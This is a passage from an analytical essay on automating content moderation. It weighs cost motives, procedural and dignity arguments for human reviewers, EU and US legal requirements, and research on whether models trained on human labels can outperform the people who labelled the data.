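Critics suspect that companies want to automate moderation mainly to save money. Moderation brings in no direct revenue, as Chakrabarti and colleagues say, so companies are always under pressure to spend less on it. Four people familiar with Meta's plan to replace human reviewers with AI told the Financial Times that it could save the company billions of dollars a year, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

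Meta replies that it will deploy each system only after it has consistently outperformed current methods, and that in early tests its systems caught more violations with fewer mistakes. Willner adds that companies have spent nearly two decades and billions of dollars trying to improve human moderation, and he doubts that more money would help much.

Both motives can be real, since a system may be cheaper and also better. But the companies' reply sets a low standard. Willner is "positive" that AI will outperform people under the conditions in which they work now, and adds that this is not a very high target. The companies chose many of those conditions, which include low pay, exhausting shifts and colleagues who leave within a year. A model that outperforms these reviewers might still do worse than reviewers with better pay, more time and longer experience, but a company trying to cut costs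 has little reason to make that comparison.

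## The view that people should decide even if machines are accurate

Most arguments for keeping human reviewers would lose their force if software stopped making mistakes. But Tarleton Gillespie wrote in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020) that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, "it is not clear that we should."

Gillespie suggested that some platforms may be too big. He was answering the argument from volume, whose supporters take the size of Facebook or YouTube as given and conclude that AI is inevitable, even though the companies chose to grow that large. No large platform is likely to shrink because of his objection, and some critics of automation have stopped hoping to reverse automation.

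The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued in April 2020 that platforms should treat the automation they were adopting during the pandemic as temporary. Writing for the EFF in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) accepted that automation is permanent and asked under what conditions companies should use it. Three days later, in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, York and McSherry (2026) made eight recommendations, including that software should help human moderators rather than replace them, that companies should disclose and audit their use of automation, and that human moderators should decide appeals.

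Much of the EFF's case is about errors, particularly in Arabic and in languages with little training data, so it would be weaker if the software improved. But the recommendation on appeals covers decisions made by people as well as by software, so that recommendation can't rest only on distrust of machines.

Suppose in 1,000 cases software made one mistake and human reviewers made 50. Anyone who still wanted a person to decide would need a reason other than accuracy, and there are at least four possible reasons.

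### A right to be heard

Courts usually let people facing a penalty give their side to someone who can change the outcome. Similarly, EFF wants users to be able to "provide context" when they appeal. The father who lost his Google account over a medical photograph of his son could have explained why he took it, which the picture alone could not show. His explanation might have led to a more accurate decision, but defenders of the right to be heard would say Google owed him a hearing even if it would not have changed the decision.

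One reply is that software can also take an explanation into account. A language model can read a long appeal and answer each point, while a contractor with a quota may only glance at it. Good enough software could provide a hearing if the purpose is to consider the relevant facts, but no software could if the purpose is to have another person listen.

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, objects to the courtroom comparison. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that moderation is a form of mass administration, and that reviewing individual decisions produces "accountability theatre". A platform makes its most important choices before anyone reports a post: which posts to amplify, which outside fact-checkers to rely on, and whether to risk removing too much or too little. A successful appeal restores one post but doesn't change those choices.

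Appeals also correct wrongful removals much more often than failures to remove. Douek told Hendrix (2022), in *The Sunday Show*, that Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of the company's decisions, had received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts had been removed as from people who wanted someone else's removed. She saw no reason to think that Facebook made 20 times as many mistakes in taking posts down as in leaving them up. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts and wrongly leaves up another 1,000. If users appeal 400 of the removals, the same ratio gives 20 appeals about the posts left up. Even flawless reviewers would then correct 40% of the wrongful removals but only 2% of the failures to remove.

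Douek would rather regulate the system. She proposes separating the staff who enforce the rules from those who lobby governments or pursue growth, along with annual moderation plans and audits. Her earlier article *Governing Online Speech* (2021) assumes that moderation will always involve error, so the useful questions are what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. She also doubts that letting users appeal to a person necessarily makes decisions more accurate.

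Kate Klonick, another law professor, replied to Douek in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). She agrees that moderation is a system, but says that individual decisions are essential parts of it and that Douek makes reformers choose between focusing on the system and focusing on individual decisions when they could do both. Klonick fears Douek's approach could undo procedural protections that advocates worked hard to win.

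She is right that a platform can both audit its software and hear appeals. But she is defending the procedures (notice, reasons and a chance to respond), and a platform could keep all of them while letting software make the final decision. Anyone who thinks a person should make that decision needs a further argument.

The practical objection is that there are too many appeals. Douek has written that reviewing even just the appealed decisions would take an impractically large workforce. The European Commission's figures suggest that this depends on how long each review takes. EU users appealed 165 million decisions in about two years, or roughly 226,000 a day across all platforms. If each reviewer handled 500 a day, at a little under a minute per case, about 450 people could look at all of them. At ten minutes per appeal, it would take about 4,700 people on duty every day. That is expensive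 but not impossible for an industry of this size, although better hearings might well attract more appeals.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Unlike a model, a person can take responsibility for a decision. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price include this among six possible reasons for keeping a human in the loop, since the law may need somebody to hold liable or to blame. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman applied those reasons to moderation in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) and found this one less relevant because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already regulates platforms' own liability. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to EU Transition Pathways' *Digital Services Act*.

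Contractors are poor candidates to hold responsible because they don't write the rules, choose the thresholds or set their own quotas, and users rarely learn who they are. If a company had contractors approve the software's decisions, it could blame them for faults they had no power to fix. An executive who can change the system is a better candidate, and a platform can have one without employing any reviewers.

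The executive still needs to be able to explain what happened. If nobody at the company knows why its model removed a post, accepting responsibility amounts to little more than an apology. Griffin and Stallman therefore want the people who supervise moderation software to understand what triggers it and to give feedback that improves its later decisions. That work requires a few well-trained specialists.

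### Public argument over the rules

Rules about hate speech or violent images settle questions on which people disagree. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) argue that AI moderation interferes with how societies develop norms about speech, a process that should involve public engagement and deliberation. In *Should AI Moderate Social Media*, an undated letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, a writer who signs as "Andrew" points out that one reader could take "Don't let them get away with this" as a demand for justice and another as encouragement to attack someone. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks AI can apply a policy but can't settle what it should be, and he wants people to debate that openly.

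However, the contractors who review content apply detailed internal rules in private, so replacing them with software would not end a democratic discussion. Publishing rules and data would help public debate more than hiring more reviewers would.

Elkin-Koren and Perel want to build disagreement into the software, through measures such as separation of functions and "contesting algorithms". For example, an outside group might run its own model on a platform's removals and challenge the ones the model would have left up. If this worked, automation could increase argument over moderation. It would also create a new dispute about who gets to run the challenging model.

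Human reviewers have the advantage that they can object to a bad rule, whereas software will apply it consistently. A reviewer who sees a rule producing absurd results can tell a manager, a researcher or a journalist. Roberts learned how moderation worked by talking to moderators, and Selena Scola's lawsuit made its dangers widely known. Outside auditors could replace some of this knowledge, but only if companies let them see enough.

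### Respect for the people affected

Some people think it is degrading for a machine to silence someone or expel them from a place where they have friends and customers. On this view, a person deserves to have another person consider their case, even if the outcome is the same.

Griffin and Stallman reject dignity as a reason for people to review every complaint. In their view, a user gains no dignity from having a "poorly paid and treated worker" in a distant country glance at a post. The reviewer's dignity also matters, particularly when the post is disturbing. Some users might also find it less respectful to have a stranger look at intimate pictures than to have a machine check them.

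But even Griffin and Stallman think that someone a platform shuts out completely should generally be able to appeal to a human representative and communicate with them, with narrow exceptions such as spam accounts. This is sensible because losing ten years of messages or a small business is a serious harm, and such cases are rare enough for a person to spend time on them. Respect is therefore a good reason to have people make the most serious decisions, but not to have them handle most of the review queue.

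### What users accept

These reasons would matter more to platforms if users rejected decisions made by software. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested this on 93 US Facebook users in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They picked nine posts that strongly divided opinion from a set of 58 real posts that might count as incitement, hate speech or misinformation. Each participant saw four decisions, one each attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. A computer chose the post and the outcome at random, so any difference between the four came from the attribution.

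Participants then rated their agreement with five statements, such as that the process could be trusted or that Facebook should keep using it. Their answers added up to a score with a range of 20 points. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Contractors scored 0.8 points higher than algorithms, but the standard error was 0.6, so the real difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 points in favour of algorithms to 2 points in favour of contractors.

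At the end, participants compared the four directly. Some named more than one.

| Process | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Users in this experiment preferred experts in particular, not just people over machines, and 42% expressed some support for the idea that groups are more trustworthy or impartial than a single moderator. The contractors, whom companies are actually replacing, did worst on all four questions, though only narrowly on which process was least trustworthy. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that expert panels can decide only a tiny share of cases.

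Participants' scores depended more on whether they agreed with a decision than on who made it. Scores differed by about 7.4 points between the two ends of the agreement scale, four times the gap between experts and algorithms. A platform that wants users to accept its decisions may therefore gain little by changing who makes them.

A larger experiment also found no general preference for human moderators. Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Common Sense or Censorship*, surveyed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal, and varied whether a human or an algorithm had deleted a post. Participants rated the algorithm as more transparent, especially when nobody gave a reason for the deletion.

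Appeals may not make people more accepting of automated decisions either. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several kinds of appeal and found that none made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than they did with no appeal.

This evidence has gaps. Pan and colleagues studied bystanders, who may care less about a hearing than someone who has just lost an account. All three experiments came before platforms used language models that can explain their decisions. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) notes that researchers still know little about how far users accept algorithmic moderation. Acceptance also doesn't show that a process is fair, since people can be content with an unfair process that favours them.

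### What European law requires

The DSA gives users at least six months to complain about a decision to remove content, reduce its visibility, suspend an account, or refuse to take down something they reported. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions on these complaints, but it is less clear whether a person has to look at each complaint.

Griffin and Stallman argue that the Act does not require a person to review each complaint. They point out that recital 58, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for complaint-handling *systems* to be "subject to human review" and does not mention review of individual complaints. A platform could then let software answer most complaints while experts examined representative samples. If a platform received 100,000 complaints a day, 20 experts who each studied 50 would cover 1% of them and could use their findings to correct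 the software.

This would probably be a better use of the experts' time, but the text doesn't clearly allow it. Article 20(6) requires that the decisions themselves be made "not solely on the basis of automated means", and a recital can't override an article, though it can help to interpret one. If software rejected a complaint that no person had seen, the platform would struggle to explain how that decision was not solely automated.

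The wording has not changed since. EUR-Lex (2026) lists the Act as in force, and a correction published in March 2026 does not affect the English version. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the rules on complaints, because users apparently could not add explanations or evidence to their appeals. The Commission objected to the lack of a proper hearing, a problem that could arise whether people or software handled the appeals. Meta denied breaking the law.

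The Act also requires a platform that restricts a post to tell the user whether it used automated means to find the post or make the decision. Users must be able to contact the company in a way that does "not solely rely on automated tools", according to *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's annotated copy of the Act.

Article 15 requires all but the smallest companies to report every year on their automated moderation, including its purposes, its safeguards and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires reports twice a year from the biggest platforms, which Peers (2026) describes as those that 10% of the EU population visit monthly. These platforms must break down accuracy by official EU language and state the number and qualifications of their human moderators for each language. Since July 2025, the Commission has required companies to collect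 these figures in a standard format, for reports due from early 2026.

These duties are closer to what Douek wants than the right to complain is, because they describe a whole system. She told Hendrix that reports that only count removals had left her "none the wiser" about how well Facebook enforced its rules. Error rates by language are more useful, but a platform could publish them without keeping any human reviewers.

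EU law is more explicit about copyright. Under Article 17(9) of the 2019 copyright directive, a decision to block or remove an upload "shall be subject to human review" if the user disputes it. The 2021 regulation on terrorist content also calls for human oversight and verification when platforms use technical tools against such material. *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?* (Enarsson, 2025) concludes that recent EU rules effectively require a mix of automation and human oversight.

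More broadly, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

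The article has no specific rule on moderation, so much depends on what counts as significant. Closing an account that someone relies on for a living probably qualifies, but deleting one joke probably doesn't. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court treated X's automated restriction of Danny Mekić's account as significant, partly because he used the account for his work. X had made the account harder to find but had not removed his posts.

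Article 22 may become more permissive. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of the situations in which companies may make fully automated decisions. Under the proposal, such a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. People would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

### Suspected abuse files in the United States

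US federal law gives users no general right to have a person review a moderation decision. American courts have instead disagreed, in criminal cases, about whether someone at the company must look at a suspected child abuse image before the police may open it without a warrant.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before they search private files. They don't need one to repeat a search that a private party has already made, because they learn nothing new, but they may not go further than the private party did. An officer can therefore usually open an attachment that a Google employee has already opened and reported. Hash matching complicates this, because the software can recognise a copy of a known image without anyone opening the new file.

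*United States v. Wilson* (2021) began when Google's software matched four images attached to emails in Luke Wilson's account with images that Google employees had classified as child sexual abuse. Google reported the four images automatically, without anyone there opening Wilson's files. An investigator in San Diego then opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this search was unlawful and threw out Wilson's federal conviction. It reasoned that the investigator had seen what the images showed, whereas Google's report had given only their category. The judges also held that a Google employee who had viewed another copy of an image had not viewed Wilson's.

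Other courts disagree. A California appeals court had already upheld the same search in a state case against Wilson. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020) also allowed officers to open files after a hash match. In *Miller*, the court reasoned that the match made it virtually certain that the officer would see the same images Google's employees had seen. The Second Circuit sided with the Ninth on this question in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

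Better software might not settle the dispute. The Ninth Circuit thought the reliability of Google's matching was relevant to whether a judge should grant a warrant, but not to whether the police needed one. Even the reasoning in *Miller* depends on an employee having seen an identical file, and when a classifier detects a new abuse image, nobody at the company has seen it before.

Where courts follow *Wilson*, platforms have a reason to make employees look at some of the worst material online, because police can then act on a report without a warrant. But the law doesn't require them to do this. Police can ask a judge for a warrant based on the hash match, and if the judge grants it, no employee needs to see the image first.

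## Can a system trained on human judgements do better than people?

Software can judge better than the people whose decisions it learned from, depending on what kind of mistakes those people make. The training argument rests on the assumption that it can't, which is intuitive because a system that copies people's decisions ought to copy their mistakes too. But psychologists were already finding counterexamples in the 1960s, and machine-learning researchers have found more since.

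Doing better than people here means outperforming the same people whose judgements the model learned from. A model trained on specialists' labels could outperform contractors without outperforming the specialists.

### How averaging removes mistakes

Suppose a platform's reviewers have labelled thousands of posts that contain the same insult, with one reviewer per post. They marked 80% of the posts as violating and 20% as acceptable. If the posts look alike to a classifier, it cannot reproduce both labels. Training penalises the classifier for giving a low probability to the label that the reviewer chose. If a share *q* of the labels say "violating" and the classifier gives that label a probability *p*, the average penalty is

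$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The classifier therefore does best by giving every such post a score of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags them all, which is what most reviewers would have done. The reviewers who misread a post or clicked the wrong button have lowered the score slightly, but they have not changed the verdict.

A classifier can average out individual reviewers' mistakes even if no two reviewers label the same post, because it pools labels from similar posts. It needs many labels, since a large model trained for too long on too few can memorise the mistakes. A platform that removes only posts the classifier scores above 0.98 is no longer following the majority of reviewers, though it may have good reasons to be cautious.

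The gain can be large. If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three of them are right is

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.942$$

so the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

Now suppose all five make the same mistake on 10% of posts, perhaps because their guidelines explain a reclaimed slur badly. If each is still right 80% of the time overall, each must be right on 88.9% of the other posts. The majority is then right on 98.8% of those other posts and none of the 10%, or 89.0% overall.

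| Reviewers voting | All mistakes independent | Same mistake on 10% of posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 90.0% |

Adding reviewers can never lift the last column above 90%, because averaging their verdicts removes random error but not the bias they share. A model that learns the majority verdict has the same limit.

Machine-learning researchers often say that a model cannot agree with a human labeller more often than two labellers agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, ran simulations in which models exceeded this limit, especially when the labellers were error-prone. For example, two independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question will agree on 68% of posts: 64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong.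 A model that was always right would agree with each of them 80% of the time. Low agreement among reviewers is therefore a poor reason to think that software can't do better.

### Models of clinicians

Lewis Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Each psychologist looked at the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on a standard personality questionnaire and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg could check these ratings against the diagnoses that hospitals and clinics had already made.

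He then built a model of each psychologist, a formula that multiplied the patient's 11 scores by fixed weights and added up the results. He chose the weights to predict the psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, and did not use the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. The typical model's correlation was 0.31. For 86% of the psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person it imitated. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

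The improvement is small, but Goldberg's mathematics shows where it came from. He split a psychologist's accuracy into two parts:

$$r = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

*G* measures how closely the psychologist's weighting of the scores resembles the best weighting, and *R<sub>e</sub>* measures how well the best weighting predicts the diagnosis. *R<sub>s</sub>* measures how consistently the psychologist follows their own weighting, and *C* measures how far their departures from it lead towards the right answer. For the typical psychologist the values were 0.68, 0.46, 0.77 and 0.08, so the first part comes to about 0.24 and the second to about 0.05. The model follows the weighting perfectly, which raises the first part to 0.31 but removes the second. The psychologists knew something that the model left out, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy slightly more than this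 knowledge raised it.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model, and a model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the model had little left to correct, and it couldn't correct mistakes the psychologists shared. A simple formula based on the diagnoses themselves reached 0.44. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a simulation of them will weigh it badly too.

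*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' judgement with formulas in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6–16%. In many studies the two were about equal.

This review is strong evidence that a consistent rule often outperforms expert intuition. It is weaker evidence about models that learn from people, because the formulas could generally use known outcomes, such as whether a patient later relapsed. A moderation classifier usually has only people's labels to learn from, so Goldberg's 0.31 is a better guide to what it could achieve than his 0.44.

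A later review, *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015), attributes the differences between doctors and formulas mainly to where each drew the line between ill and healthy. A formula may catch more illness than doctors do just because it has a lower threshold for diagnosis, and the same may be true of a classifier that catches more hate speech than reviewers do.

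### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, the psychologist who had collected Goldberg's data, also made the best-known argument for the other side. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he imagined a formula that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible who learned that the professor had just broken his leg would disregard the formula. People can recognise a rare, decisive fact that the formula's designer never thought to include.

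In many moderation cases, a reviewer may know a fact that should override the classifier's prediction. "See you at the bridge tonight" is an ordinary message, unless the reviewer has heard that a gang has arranged a fight there. A classifier trained on last year's posts would let it through.

Reviewers sometimes know an unusual fact that the software misses, but such cases have to be fairly common before they make people more accurate overall. Suppose software is right on 95% of ordinary posts and a reviewer on 90%, and that in 1% of all posts an unusual fact makes the software wrong and the reviewer right. The software is still more accurate, by about 94% to 90%. The unusual posts would have to make up nearly 5% of the total before the reviewer caught up.

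This calculation counts every mistake equally, which favours the software. If the 1% includes the threats that people carry out, a platform might reasonably prefer the reviewer's mistakes. But the reviewer has to know the decisive fact. Contractors who spend under a minute on a post, often without having seen the rest of the conversation, may have less information about it than a language model whose prompt includes the author's recent posts. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interviews with the patient, although an interview is where one might expect to hear about a broken leg.

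Meehl's argument therefore supports letting people step in more strongly than it supports having them decide every case. Goldberg's formula was also far cruder than current software. It could only add up 11 numbers, while a large language model can process a statement that somebody's leg is broken and infer why it matters. Such a model will miss a decisive fact mainly when the fact is not in its input or is too recent for its training.

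### Chess players and simulated experts

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a modern model trained only to imitate people could outperform them. They trained networks similar to language models on chess games from the site Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The networks learned to predict the next move without being given the rules or any information about which players were better.

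A network of this kind gives every possible move a probability. If it picks moves at random according to those probabilities, it blunders about as often as the players it learned from. If it always plays the most likely move, it in effect takes a majority vote among those players. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, picking at random can never beat the best of the players, but always playing the most likely move can.

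The networks behaved as predicted. One had learned from players rated up to 1000 and the other from players rated up to 1300, and both played at about 1500 when they chose the most likely move. Under the usual rating formula, a 1500-rated player would take more than 90% of the points against a 1000-rated opponent. Most of the gain came from a few positions where weaker players sometimes blunder but rarely all make the same blunder.

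A third network, trained on the moves of players rated up to 1500, did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those players' moves varied less, leaving fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. They also say that their networks only removed errors and showed no sign of producing ideas that a human expert couldn't have had.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined what happens when the teachers know different things. The researchers created simulated experts who wrote about a world of fictional people and places. In one experiment, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong at random. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

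That result depends on the wrong votes being split among many answers. If 20 of 100 experts name the right birthplace and the other 80 name dozens of different towns, the right answer still gets the most votes. A moderation decision often has only two options, so all the wrong votes go to the same one, and averaging helps only where most reviewers are right. If 80% of reviewers misjudge a type of post, a model trained on their labels will misjudge it too.

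Averaging reviewers' labels can do harm when most of them misread a post. Suppose one reviewer in five knows the dialect and sees that a post is a joke, while the other four take it for a threat. The only informed label is then discarded as an error. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can avoid this problem if experts write more often about what they know. In their experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. Platforms do something similar when they route posts to reviewers who know the language, and they would lose this advantage if they assigned posts at random.

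The models could sometimes also combine knowledge from different experts. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that each required two facts, and no single expert knew both. A model answered 34% correctly, while a simple guessing method got 20%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. A moderation model might combine one reviewer's knowledge of a slang term with another's knowledge of the group that uses it, though the experiment did not test cases this messy.

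### Weak teachers and strong students

A student who already knows a lot may also surpass a teacher without averaging, by understanding what the teacher is getting at and ignoring the teacher's errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model as the teacher and a large one as the student. They wanted to learn how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

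They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with mistakes. They then trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. The share of the gap that the student closed is

$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{best possible} - \text{teacher}}$$

For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the large model trained on correct answers scores 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has closed half the gap.

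Across 22 language tasks, including questions about ethics and common sense, students nearly always beat their teachers. GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for trusting its own confident answers over the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the share of the gap typically closed from about 25% to nearly 80%.

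The results were much worse on the task that most resembles moderation, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The students usually closed only about 10% of the gap. A model may correct for a bad label more easily on a science question, which it can already answer correctly, than on a question about what people find acceptable.

Burns and colleagues also showed that the pattern of mistakes matters, as well as their number. When they flipped labels at random, the student did far better than the labels it learned from. When the teacher's mistakes were easy for the student to predict, it copied them and barely improved. In one test they flipped the labels of the longest texts, and the student quickly learned that error. Reviewers with a quota might similarly skim long posts and approve them, and a classifier could easily learn from this that long posts are acceptable.

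Theoretical work since then has mostly confirmed this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the student's limits mainly to the teacher and the training objective, and warns that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear regression, a simple case in which a student can filter out much of a teacher's noise but is still limited by the teacher's blind spots. The student ignores information that it could have learned to use from better labels.

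The most accurate reviewer is not always the best one for a model to learn from, a point that *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) develops mathematically. For example, one reviewer might be right 85% of the time but always make the same kind of mistake, while another is right 80% of the time and errs at random. With enough labels, a model trained on the first reviewer's decisions will learn the mistake and stay near 85%, while a model trained on the second's can average out the random errors and do much better.

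### When no checkmate settles who was right

Content reviewers work fast, get tired and click the wrong button, and a model trained on many of their labels can average out those mistakes. Averaging might have helped a great deal with Willner's twelve Facebook employees, who agreed unanimously on only about 40% of images. If each was right 93% of the time and they erred independently, their majority would almost never have been wrong. A model could provide something close to that majority verdict on every image, while a platform could hardly afford to have twelve people look at each one.

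But moderators probably judge less independently than chess players, because platforms train them to agree. This training removes random error, which a model could have averaged out anyway, and may replace it with shared errors that the model will learn.

Moderation also lacks a clear test of success like checkmate in chess. Zhang and colleagues could show that their networks had improved because the networks won games, and Goldberg could check predictions against the hospitals' diagnoses. A platform usually has to score its model against more human labels, and the people who supply them may disagree about what is correct.

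One response is to treat the consensus as the correct answer. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 estimated how appropriate people would find the behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in people's average ratings, and it predicted the average better than individual people did. This is probably the closest of these experiments to moderation, and it suggests that a model can predict a community's norms better than a typical member can. But a model that did well on this test would reproduce any prejudice that most of the raters shared, and a platform's rules may deliberately depart from what most people think.

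Another response is to use pooled human labels as an imperfect substitute for the truth. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that a model's score against such labels can serve as a lower bound on its real accuracy, because the model is marked wrong when it is right and the labels are not. Human labels alone could then be enough to show that a model is more accurate than people.

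This requires the model's mistakes to be unrelated to the panel's, but a model trained on labels from similar people may share the panel's mistakes. For example, two models could be scored against the majority verdict of the five reviewers who share a mistake on 10% of posts. The first model is always right, so it agrees with the panel on 89.0% of posts. The second has learned the shared mistake and is right about everything else, so it agrees with the panel on 99.0% of posts, though its real accuracy is 90%. The test therefore scores the worse model ten points higher and overstates its accuracy by nine points.

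To find mistakes that reviewers and the model share, somebody who knows the rule's intended meaning has to recheck a random sample of posts, including those that everyone agreed about. A platform can't find these mistakes by sending experts only the posts on which reviewers disagree, because the reviewers and the model mostly give the same wrong answer on the affected posts. If a shared mistake affects 10% of posts, a random sample of 200 will contain about 20 examples.

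## Do moderation systems need a constant supply of human decisions?

The second half of the training argument is that rules and language keep changing, so platforms will always need new human decisions to train their software. Even software that outperforms the people who trained it could fail on new slang. How many decisions platforms need depends largely on how they specify what the software should flag.

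### Cases, examples and written rules

A platform can train a classifier on thousands of labelled posts, or give a language model only the written policy, a method known as "policy as prompt". A middle option is to include a few dozen past decisions in the model's prompt, along with the post under review.

When a rule changes, a platform that uses examples has to find and replace the affected ones. This is less work than relabelling a classifier's training posts, but more than editing a sentence of the policy.

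OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models built for policy as prompt, which take a policy and a piece of content and give a verdict with reasoning. With an internal version, OpenAI can change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. The company also publishes ready-made policies as prompts, such as those for protecting teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

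These models still depend on human decisions. OpenAI trained the internal version by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to judge each item correctly under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model managed this for 46.3% of items, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from. (The test is harsh, because one mistake spoils the whole item. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent mistakes, would get all five right only 47% of the time.)

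Training taught gpt-oss-safeguard a general skill that it can apply to rules it has never seen. This training requires many human decisions at the start, but not necessarily a constant supply. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a platform that wants the highest accuracy on a complex risk may choose to keep collecting labels.

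### Policy text against past decisions on Bluesky

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared written policy with past decisions. Its test, ModerationBench, uses 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, in four groups of 1,000: a random sample, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets.

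Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, after practising on 100 posts and writing down how to treat difficult cases. A third settled the disagreements they couldn't resolve by discussion. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.813, which is high for moderation. In the random group, they disagreed on only 31 posts and resolved 21 of those by discussion. But none of the labels came from professional moderators, and the researchers judged each post without the surrounding conversation or any linked pages.

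They found 2.7% of the random posts unsafe. "Unsafe" covers nudity and rudeness as well as threats and gore, and Bluesky allows some of this material if it carries a warning label.

The full prompt for the policy method was about 3,000 words long and contained a definition of each label, Bluesky's community guidelines, and detailed rules on what counts and what is exempt. The prompt for the other method contained ten past Bluesky decisions for each label and ten safe posts. Google's Gemini 3.5 gave the best results. Gemma 4 is a smaller Google model that anyone can download. The table converts their scores on the random posts into approximate counts per 1,000 posts, of which about 27 were unsafe.

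| System | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 with written policy | 18 | 9 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 with past decisions | 18 | 9 | 16 | 0.59 |
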